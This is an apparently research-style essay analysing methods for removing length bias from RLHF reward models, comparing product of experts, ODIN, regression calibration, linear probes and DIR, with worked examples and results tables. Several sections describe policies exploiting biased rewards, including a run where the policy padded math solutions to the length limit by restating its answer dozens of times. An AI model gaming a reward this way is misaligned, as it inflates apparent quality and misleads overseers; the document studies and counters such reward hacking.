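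An expert that sees only length gets a weight of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The annotator doesn't care about length at all, but length is the expert's only clue to quality, so the expert uses it. The main model then trains with $b = 0.5 \times \text{length}$ held fixed. The sum $r + b$ has to match the annotator, whose weights are 1 and 0, so

$$r = \text{quality} - 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

An ordinary reward model trained on the same data would have learned quality alone, so here debiasing created a bias against length. (Without the linear approximation, the expert's weight is about 0.44 for normally distributed differences, but the result has the same sign.) The weights have the same ratio as in the earlier balancing example because both procedures make the score uncorrelated with length. In this data a good measure of quality *should* correlate with length, so a developer who checks for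 zero correlation would mistake the distortion for success.

Many annotators probably like length for its own sake. If the annotator has an additional weight $\lambda$ on length, the expert learns $0.5 + \lambda$, and the main model gets a weight of $\lambda - (0.5 + \lambda) = -0.5$ regardless of $\lambda$.

| Annotator's own weight on length | Ordinary reward model | Length expert | Main model |
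|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

So the frozen expert removes all of the annotator's preference for length, however strong. It also removes the part of length that was a proxy for quality. If the right weight on length is zero, the method helps when $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and hurts when $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

The expert's input includes length but not quality. If it included both, the expert would give length a weight of only $\lambda$, and subtracting that part would be correct. Lamparth and colleagues define bias removal similarly, by fitting the reward to several features at once and subtracting only one feature's contribution. But their features are surface attributes such as length and sycophancy, not quality, and a developer who could measure quality directly would have little need for a reward model.

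### Two experts trained together

Shen and colleagues, in 2023, did not use a length-only expert, and they did not freeze it. Their main expert was a 7-billion-parameter model, and their bias expert was a 560-million-parameter model that read the same prompts and answers. They trained both at once on the combined loss. (The formula in the paper adds logarithms of the two raw scores, which is undefined for a negative score. The natural reading is $\sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b)$.)

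Both experts receive the full input, so the split between them depends on the smaller one's handicaps. It has less capacity, and its input contains added random noise, which is meant to obscure the meaning but not the length. It also has a higher learning rate, on the theory that small models with high learning rates pick up simpler patterns. According to the paper, this rate is typically three times the main expert's, but the listed settings make it 1.6 times.

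Shen and colleagues trained on two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) comparisons and a set called rm-static. They then dropped the bias expert and optimized policies against the main expert with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at $\beta = 0.05$. For a policy that started from an Alpaca model, the average answer length was as follows. (The paper gives no unit, but the figures exceed its limit of 512 tokens, so they are probably characters.)

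| Dataset | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 |

The debiased reward prevented a little over half of the growth in length. The effect was much smaller for policies whose outputs grew less under the ordinary reward. On HH, the output length of a policy based on BLOOMZ was 513 with the ordinary reward and 507 with the debiased one.

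Quality is harder to judge. The paper claims higher reward scores for the method, but its results show scores that are about equal. On HH, four of the five reward models used as judges scored the Alpaca policy trained with the debiased reward slightly lower than the ordinary one. It did better in direct comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. Human raters preferred it 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 chose it 59.6% of the time, but the human evaluation used only a limited number of samples.

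Shorter answers of equal or better quality are an improvement, but it isn't clear that the method produced them by separating out length. When Shen and colleagues increased the bias expert from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7%. Length is such a simple feature that a model using only length shouldn't gain ten points from being larger. The main expert was less than one point more accurate at each of those sizes, so the supposedly bias-only expert had learned most of what the main expert had learned about the labels.

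On rm-static, a policy trained on the bias expert alone scored higher than the debiased policy under four of the five reward models, but lower than the starting model under the fifth. The bias expert, which debiasing discards, may therefore capture a good deal of quality, or those four reward models may share its biases. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A later comparison was less favorable. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a policy trained with product of experts won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answer quality, but only 11.4% after a correction for answer length. In a second setting, the figures were 7.1% and 3.3%. Much of the policy's success still came from length. The paper was testing a competing method and reports that this competitor scored best after the length correction,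 so a neutral comparison would be more convincing.

### Two heads on one reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the split explicit. Their reward model has one shared body and two linear output heads, one for quality and one for length. The ranking loss uses the sum of the two heads, which is again $\sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b)$. They cite an earlier result that models can't learn to separate such components without supervision or built-in assumptions, and they add two terms to the loss:

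- A correlation term pushes the length head's score to correlate with answer length and the quality head's score not to.
- An orthogonality term pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular.

They also fix the scale of the weights, because otherwise a quality head of zero would satisfy both terms. They train the policy on the quality head alone.

In the linear example, these terms give the same result as the frozen expert. The sum is quality, and subtracting a multiple of length from it leaves a remainder uncorrelated with length only if that remainder is $\text{quality} - 0.5 \times \text{length}$. So ODIN is better defined than the method of Shen and colleagues, but it can have the same distortion.

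The real model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. On test data, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Despite the near-zero correlation, the quality head still favored longer answers. It was right on 82.4% of the pairs where the winner was longer and on only 45.4% of the pairs where the winner was shorter. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73%. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78%.

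A score can have no correlation with length and still often favor the longer answer, because the correlation term compares answers to different prompts. As the previous section showed, the ranking loss ignores any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. The model can therefore reduce the measured correlation by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that usually get long answers, without changing its preference within any pair. It isn't known whether this happened in ODIN, but measuring the correlation within each prompt would have ruled it out.

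ODIN's policy results were good for their time. Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar average lengths, which is fairer than comparing raw win rates when the judge may favor long answers. GPT-4 scored the best ODIN policies above the best ordinary ones at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary ones benefited from length penalties, reward clipping and a larger search over settings. Eight college students, who rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, also preferred ODIN.

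ODIN's correlation term measures only linear dependence on length, though the quality head's rank correlations with length were also close to zero. A later paper, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), instead penalizes the reward's correlation with the predictions of a separate model fitted to the length bias.

### A label to predict and an objective to maximize

The algebra of product of experts transfers to reward models intact, but an error in the split has different consequences.

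Suppose an NLI model still penalizes word overlap after debiasing. It predicts the label with the highest probability, so the penalty changes the prediction only if it changes which label ranks first, not if it only lowers the model's confidence. The drop on the easy half of HANS suggests that the penalty is sometimes large enough to do this, which gives some items the wrong label.

A length penalty changes the policy everywhere, even where it doesn't change which of two answers gets the higher reward. Suppose the reward is $\text{quality} - 0.5 \times \text{length}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If two answers are equally good but one is a standard deviation shorter, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one by $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$.

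The loss in quality is easy to calculate if quality and length in the reference policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution, again with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5. Optimizing for quality alone raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average length by $0.5/\beta$. Optimizing the debiased reward leaves average length unchanged and raises average quality by only $0.75/\beta$. Some of the loss comes from the debiased reward's smaller scale, which a developer can offset by lowering $\beta$. At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the quality gain is still about 13% smaller with the debiased reward. That loss may be acceptable if the annotators strongly favored length, but it has no benefit in the case where they judged by quality alone.

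An experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows a distortion of this kind in a trained policy. It doesn't use product of experts, but it performs the same subtraction, removing a length-only curve from a fixed model's score. Four training runs used the result directly as the reward and differed only in how much of the curve they subtracted. With no subtraction, answers became 35% shorter. In the two runs with partial subtraction, answer length changed by −4% and +13%. With the full curve subtracted, answers became 34% longer and ran into the length limit. The paper attributes both the 35% decrease and the 34% increase to the policy exploiting the reward, since length doesn't in itself make an answer more correct. Full debiasing replaced a bias towards short answers with a bias of similar size towards long ones.

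## Biases that vary by degree

A developer has to estimate a reward model's length bias before subtracting it from the scores. This bias is more complex than most of the classic NLI shortcuts because length takes hundreds of values, and the bias can differ in size, and even in sign, across that range.

### From a split to a curve

A negation word is either in an NLI hypothesis ($z = 1$) or not ($z = 0$). Every function of $z$ has the form $a + cz$, so the single number $c$ describes any effect the word has on its own. The examples also split into those where the shortcut gives the right label and those where it gives the wrong one. HANS makes this split for full word overlap, and the accuracy gap between its two halves measures the bias.

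A reward model's length bias could add some amount $h(\ell)$ to the score of an answer with $\ell$ tokens, where $h$ is a curve that might rise steeply and then flatten out, or rise and then fall. In a preference pair, this contributes $h(\ell_w) - h(\ell_l)$ to the difference in scores. Unless $h$ is a straight line, that contribution depends on both lengths and not only on the difference between them. An extra 100 tokens may change the score a lot in a short answer and hardly at all in a long one.

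One can still sort pairs by whether the longer answer won, as in the ODIN results, but this split can hide a strong bias toward medium-length answers. If a reward model overrates the longer of two short answers and underrates the longer of two long ones, the two errors can cancel, making the model look unbiased.

Some NLI shortcuts also vary by degree, such as hypothesis length or partial word overlap. Testing the extreme case of full overlap was mostly enough for NLI researchers, because debiasing a classifier doesn't change how much overlap its future inputs have. But a policy can make its answers whatever length earns the most reward, so a length correction has to be accurate at every length the policy can reach.

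### Subtracting a function of length

The simplest correction is a linear penalty, which takes a fixed amount off the score for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y)$$

If one answer has $\Delta$ more tokens than another, the penalty multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by $e^{-\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. In training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, the strongest penalty of this form reduced average answer length to 170 tokens, from 204 without a penalty, but it had side effects on other features. They also point out that R-DPO, a variant of DPO, has the same ideal policy as a fixed penalty per token.

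Subtracting a best-fitting line from the reward can remove its correlation with length and still leave a large bias. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing after that, and answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 600. The best-fitting line rises by 0.5 points per 100 tokens. After subtracting it, the reward still rises at that rate up to 300 tokens and then falls at the same rate. The correlation with length is now zero, but a 300-token answer gets 1.5 points more than an equally good answer at either end of the range. At $\beta = 0.5$, this difference multiplies the odds of the 300-token answer by about 20.

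Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the curve instead of assuming a line. Their calibration works on the scores of a finished reward model:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat h(\ell(y))$$

They obtain $\hat h$ by locally weighted regression. At each length, this method fits a line to the scores of the answers closest to that length, giving nearer answers more weight, and uses the line's height there as the value of $\hat h$. Together, these values form a curve. When Lamparth and colleagues re-ran the calibration, they used the nearest third of the answers at each point and three extra rounds of fitting to reduce the influence of outliers. In the example above, $\hat h$ would follow both the rise and the plateau, so subtracting it would remove the bias.

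The calibration assumes that true quality doesn't change with length on average. Otherwise, $\hat h$ also includes the effect of quality. The constant $\gamma$ lets the user adjust for prompts where this assumption fails. According to Lamparth's paper, Huang and colleagues got their best RewardBench accuracy near $\gamma = 1.4$, which means subtracting 40% more than the estimated bias.

FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also allows for a curve but uses it during training. A small separate model learns a function $f(\ell)$ that describes how the reward depends on length, and the reward model then pays a penalty for correlating with it. In outline, the loss is

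$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big|\text{corr}\big(r(x,y),\, f(\ell(y))\big)\big|$$

This would catch the 300-token peak if $f$ had the right shape, whereas ODIN's penalty on correlation with length itself would not. But it only covers the curve that the small model found. If $f$ stays fixed, the reward model can develop a different dependence on length that is uncorrelated with $f$.

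### Corrections inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid fitting a function of length altogether. They work with the hidden state $h$, the vector from which a reward model computes its score for an answer. (This $h$ is unrelated to the bias curve above.) They average $h$ over verbose correct answers to a set of questions, and again over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to unit length, is a linear probe $p$:

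$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The second formula removes the component of $h$ along $p$, completely if $\alpha = 1$. If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the corrected score is $r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. This formula also subtracts from the score, but it subtracts an internal signal of verbosity instead of a function of the token count, so two answers of equal length can get different corrections.

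Fein and colleagues tested the probe on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They compared the score of an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with the scores of a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher.

| Reward model | Concise, original | Verbose, original | Verbose, probe removed |
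|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, favored long answers so heavily that it looked competent on them, but without the length signal it did no better than guessing. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong answer above a right but wordy one. Fein and colleagues point out that developers curated these models' training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and that this can overshoot. The probe reduced the bias in both directions, and for the newer models it changed accuracy on concise answers by less than one point.

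A single direction doesn't always capture the whole bias. In a related test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise answers by their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the second classifier scored 0.51 for the AllenAI model but 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model. Removing the length probe lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper calls this non-inferior, but its margin of 5 points is as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the small size of the drop is better evidence that accuracy held up than passing the test is.

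DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, uses mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. It can therefore detect a dependence of any shape, including the 300-token peak. The objective is

$$\max_r \; I(c;\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(c;\, b)$$

where $c$ is the reward model's predicted preference between answers $y$ and $\bar y$, and $b$ is a biasing attribute of the pair, such as which answer is longer. Neither term is practical to compute exactly. Maximizing a lower bound on the first term turns out to be the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training. For the second, DIR uses an upper bound:

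$$I(c;b) \;\le\; I(H;b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}[\log q(b \mid H)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)\,p(b)}[\log q(b \mid H)]$$

Here $H$ contains the hidden states of both answers, and $q$ is a small network that predicts $b$ from them. The first expectation uses each pair's own attribute, and the second uses attributes from randomly chosen pairs. If $q$ does better on the former, the hidden states carry information about the bias. Training alternates between improving $q$ and changing the reward model to shrink the gap. (The debiasing loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so minimizing it would increase the gap, but the text makes the intention clear.)

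The second inequality is only reliable if $q$ is accurate, so a small gap might mean that $q$ is weak. The bound is also stricter than the objective requires. It pushes all information about $b$ out of the hidden states, although a reward model needs some of it to check whether an answer obeys a word limit. The weight $\lambda$ sets the compromise. DIR beat product of experts on AlpacaEval after the correction for length.

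### Why a pooled correlation misleads

The AllenAI model penalized verbose answers in the math test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Removing the length probe increased the correlation to 0.44, so by that measure alone, the correction made a bias towards long answers worse.

The number is a pooled correlation, which means that it compares answers to different prompts. A small example shows how misleading this can be:

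| Prompt | Answer length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.00 |
| A | 200 | 3.00 |
| B | 500 | 1.75 |
| B | 600 | 2.75 |

Length and score have zero correlation across these four answers, but within each prompt the longer answer scores one point higher. A policy never chooses between an answer to A and an answer to B, so only the difference within each prompt affects it. At $\beta = 0.5$, that difference multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 7.4 under both prompts.

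In general, the pooled covariance has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(\ell, r \mid x)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

The first term is the average covariance within a prompt, and the second is the covariance between the prompts' averages. In the example they are +25 and −25. The second term includes $a(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on the optimal policy. So two reward models that lead to the same policy can have very different pooled correlations.

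The same problem affects corrections that developers estimate from pooled data. In the example, the best-fitting line is flat, so a linear correction subtracts nothing and the bias stays. A correction can also create a bias. Suppose both answers to A score 2 and both answers to B score 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but the best-fitting line through all four points rises by 0.47 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it penalizes the longer answer to each prompt by 0.47 points.

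### Published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues tested for this by re-evaluating the regression calibration and the linear probe on the same five reward models. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model, before and after correction, picked the answer it scored highest. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, made up of 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

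On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, so it worked very well by the measure it targets. The next table shows the correlations within prompts.

| Reward model | Original | Calibration | Probe removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
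| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers to the same prompt. Three had previously favored longer ones, while the AllenAI model's existing preference for shorter ones grew stronger. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With the probe removed, it fell to 0.035.

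On GSM8K, calibration moved the newer models in the opposite direction. Their within-prompt correlations rose from between −0.024 and +0.030 to between +0.074 and +0.146. A plausible explanation is that hard problems get longer answers and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length within each problem. This is the same effect as in the second example, with the signs reversed.

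Calibration had mixed effects on quality. Lamparth and colleagues compared the answers picked before and after correction on AlpacaEval, using a length-adjusted win rate where 50% means no change. Calibration scored significantly worse than no correction for the AllenAI model (48.7%) and Skywork-Qwen 8B (48.2%). It gave small gains for DeBERTa (50.4%) and Skywork-Qwen 0.6B (51.2%), and made no clear difference for Skywork-Llama (50.1%). Skywork-Qwen 0.6B had the largest gain even though it had the strongest length dependence after calibration, so the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict quality either. All of these differences are under two points, and the win rate can still shift when answer length changes.

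On GSM8K, calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the probe raised the average to 62.8%, but this gain came entirely from DeBERTa, and the newer models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, removing the probe won more than 51% of comparisons for four models but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model, which was worse than with calibration.

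Three of the researchers had also worked on the linear probe, and the team used the calibration at $\gamma = 1$ without tuning it, so the comparison between the two methods isn't neutral. The finding about pooled correlation doesn't depend on which method performs better, because the same corrected scores produced both the pooled correlation of 0.037 and the within-prompt figures.

A developer can avoid this error by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths before fitting. Lamparth and colleagues define a centered version of their linear correction that does this. In the four-answer example, it would give the true slope of one point per 100 tokens. The re-evaluation did not include a centered version of the regression calibration, so it is unclear how much of the damage centering would have prevented.

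Even a within-prompt correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect in points. Rescaling the scores leaves all correlations unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as changing $\beta$. Debiasing often changes the scale of the scores, so Lamparth's paper recommends reporting their standard deviation before and after.

### How much to subtract

A correction with the right shape can still have the wrong strength, and the best strength can differ between models. Fein and colleagues varied the correction strength $\alpha$ for another graded feature, expressed confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, this correlation rose from 0.18 without correction to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$, then fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For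 the AllenAI model, it peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$, and by $\alpha = 1$ it had fallen to 0.10, well below its uncorrected value of 0.27.

The four training runs in *Unlocking the Critic*, introduced in the previous section, show what different strengths do to a policy. The reward in these runs comes from a critic, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the final reward, rather than from a preference reward model. This critic had learned to predict whether a solution to a math problem would be correct. The researchers froze it and used its prediction as the reward for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

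The critic gave short solutions higher scores, largely because they were more often correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while the share of correct solutions fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. This looks like the effect of an imperfect measure of quality, as in the earlier example with noisy inputs. A critic that can't fully check a solution predicts better if it also uses length, though it then underrates long solutions that are correct. Using length is reasonable in a forecast, but when the forecast becomes the reward, the policy can raise its reward by writing less.

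To estimate the bias, the researchers grouped solutions by length and measured how each group's average score differed from the overall average, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. They then averaged the two results into a single curve. Unlike the pooled regression, this method keeps the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions out of the curve, but it requires knowing which solutions are correct. The curve runs from +0.108 for the shortest solutions to −0.129 for the longest.

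Of the four runs, one subtracted nothing, one subtracted the full curve, and the other two subtracted a curve held constant beyond 2,828 or 3,558 tokens. The paper measures debiasing strength as the spread of the correction among eight solutions to one problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. It reports accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

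| Debiasing strength | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Length changed with debiasing strength, and linear interpolation between the two middle runs suggests that it would stay the same at a strength of about 20%. This figure could not be read from the fitted curve, which implied that full correction was right. The accuracy figures are rough because there was only one run per strength, the runs had different durations, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The reversal in length is much too large to be explained by that kind of noise.

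The overshoot may have occurred partly because a single curve is used for both correct and incorrect solutions. After debiasing with a similar curve, fitted for the paper's main experiments, the correlation between score and length was −0.26 among correct solutions and +0.22 among incorrect ones. A policy could then raise its score by making its incorrect solutions longer. By the end of the fully debiased run, 97% of solutions were hitting the length limit, and the policy was restating its answer dozens of times per solution.

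The paper's remedy is to make the reward binary again. A solution earns 1 if its debiased score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so past the threshold, changing its length earns nothing more. In three runs of more than 300 steps with this reward, smoothed length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Debiasing was still necessary, because a run with a threshold but no debiasing shortened its solutions by 20% in 100 steps. The best runs with the binary reward reached 26.2%, below the 29.2% peak.

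A fixed threshold works for a critic that predicts the probability that a solution is correct, because 0.5 means roughly the same thing for every problem. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a developer would have to remove the offset before applying a fixed threshold, for example by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt.

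## Features that are partly genuine

Even a correction with the right shape can remove something that should stay. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length on the benchmark RM-Bench, and DIR lowered it to 0.468. A good measure of quality may itself correlate with length, as in the earlier example of the frozen length expert, so 0.468 could be too high, too low or about right, depending on why length and quality go together. The paper calls the correlation undesirable, which would mean that DIR left most of the problem in place.

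### Three relations between length and quality

Take two prompts, "How do I replace the inner tube of a bicycle tire?" and "What is the capital of Australia?"

A longer answer can include content that the reader needs. A usable answer to the bicycle question covers removing the wheel, levering out the tire, looking for whatever caused the puncture and fitting the new tube. That might take 150 words, and a 20-word answer would have to skip steps. The other question needs only a one-word answer, "Canberra".

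Length can also correlate with quality without causing it. Suppose the answers in a dataset come from a strong model that writes full sentences and a weak model that is terse. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" beats "Sydney" because it is correct, and adding words to "Sydney" wouldn't make it a better answer.

Length can also impress the judge without adding anything. An annotator might prefer an answer that follows "Canberra" with a paragraph on the city's founding because it looks thorough, or an answer about bicycles that opens with remarks on the importance of tire maintenance.

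The longer answer wins in all of these cases, so the labels look the same, but the cases need different treatment. A reward model should score the complete bicycle answer higher, ideally because of its steps rather than its word count. Length that only accompanies quality helps to predict labels as long as the answers come from the same two models, but it is unsafe as a reward because a policy can learn to write long wrong answers. If length only impresses the judge, the developer should remove its effect even though it predicts the labels well. A correlation between reward and length, or a curve fitted to the two, combines all of these effects.

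### Necessary and irrelevant features in NLI

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a model should rely to some extent on the best-known NLI shortcuts. Some features, such as the director's name in a film review, are irrelevant to the label. Others are necessary for predicting the label but not sufficient. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and nobody could get the label right while ignoring the "not".

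They make the distinction precise with two probabilities from the study of causation. Take a text with label $y$, in which feature $X_i$ has the value $x_i$ and everything else is $x_{-i}$. Write $Y(\cdot)$ for the label that the text would have after a change to the feature. The probability of necessity is

$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y = y\big)$$

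and the probability of sufficiency is

$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y \neq y\big)$$

For PN, we start with a text that has both the feature and the label, replace the feature with something else that fits, and ask how likely the label is to change. For PS, we start with a text that has neither and ask how likely the label is to appear when we add the feature. Joshi and his co-authors average both over many texts and define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$. The director's name has a PN and a PS of about zero. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS, since adding it to a hypothesis about something unrelated doesn't produce a contradiction. Word overlap also has a high PN and a low PS, in its case for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not if we change "doctor" to "guard"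 in the hypothesis.

In these terms, length is necessary but not sufficient for a good answer to the bicycle question. A complete answer cut to one word would lose the comparison, but padding a bad answer doesn't make it good. Length is irrelevant to the capital question.

Joshi and colleagues then tested what debiasing does to each kind of feature, using RoBERTa-large. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Their necessary feature was word overlap. In one experiment, they balanced the labels within each group of examples (with and without "!!", or with high and low overlap), trained on one group and tested on both. The model did about equally well with and without "!!". But models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their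 training data. A plausible reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. For example, inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires some knowledge of geography, which high-overlap pairs rarely do.

In another experiment, they erased each feature from the model's hidden states by repeatedly finding a direction that predicts it and projecting that direction out. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly. Overlap took around 300 rounds to erase, and by then accuracy had dropped sharply on pairs that have high overlap but no entailment. So many rounds probably also removed other information, but the result fits the theory, because a model needs information about which words overlap to determine whether their arrangement matters.

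Ordinary debiasing doesn't erase overlap in this way. After product of experts, a simple classifier could detect overlap from the hidden states at least as easily as before (4.2 on a measure of extractability, against 3.5). This is harmless if the aim is to stop the model from relying on overlap *alone*, though it would look like a failure if the aim were to remove the feature. DIR's penalty is designed for something closer to removal.

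Necessary features also make challenge sets harder to interpret. To change the label but keep the word overlap, the test's designer has to change something else. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed items in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed high-overlap pairs in MNLI. HANS uses passives and other constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low score on HANS may be partly due to unfamiliar grammar.

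### Uninformative and invariant features

There are two natural ways to say that a feature shouldn't matter, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that neither implies the other. A feature is uninformative if knowing it alone doesn't help predict the label, so that $P(Y \mid X_i)$ is the same for every value of $X_i$. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, which implies that every word in an ideal dataset would be uninformative.

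Eisenstein's counterexamples are short food reviews made up of a dish, a verb and an adjective. Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticize sushi, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. A review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time, so the dish is informative about sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't make the review less positive, so sentiment is invariant to the dish.

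Conversely, a feature can be uninformative by itself but still affect the sentiment. Suppose four endings are equally common: "is great", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't great". Half of the reviews with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "great", but changing "isn't" to "is" or "great" to "disappointing" flips the sentiment.

Preference data can have the second structure. If half of the prompts are like the bicycle question and half are like the capital question, the longer answer may win half the time overall, even though length matters a lot for each prompt. This pattern would also fit Eldagla and colleagues' finding that the wordier answer wins only about half the time.

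Eisenstein also points out that neither criterion separates the negation from the adjective, although a model should ideally learn sentiment from "great" rather than from "isn't". He concludes that researchers can tell which correlations are harmful only from knowledge of the task. So NLI and reward modeling differ here in degree. Both have features that a good model must use without relying on them alone. But NLI researchers can usually edit a sentence, ask people for the new label and get broad agreement, and each of these steps is harder when the feature is length in reward modeling.

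### The missing counterfactual

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward that is counterfactually invariant to length. If $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been with length $z$, this means

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

As they say themselves, it is very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50. One could halve the bicycle answer by dropping steps, by tightening the sentences or, if it contains any padding, by deleting that. These edits give answers of different quality, so "the same answer at half the length" doesn't describe any particular text. (Some methods construct approximate pairs anyway.)

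Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, that the reward should be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the training loss when the reward distribution differs between bins. They describe independence as necessary for invariance, meaning that any invariant reward would satisfy it.

This follows from their causal diagram only if nothing influences both length and quality. In Eisenstein's pizza example, a perfect sentiment score is invariant to the dish but still correlates with it. Similarly, if a strong model writes longer answers and gets more of them right, a reward based purely on correctness will correlate with length, even though padding an answer could never raise the reward. So when length accompanies quality, a reward can be invariant to length without being independent of it, and enforcing independence can create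 a bias against length, as the frozen expert did.

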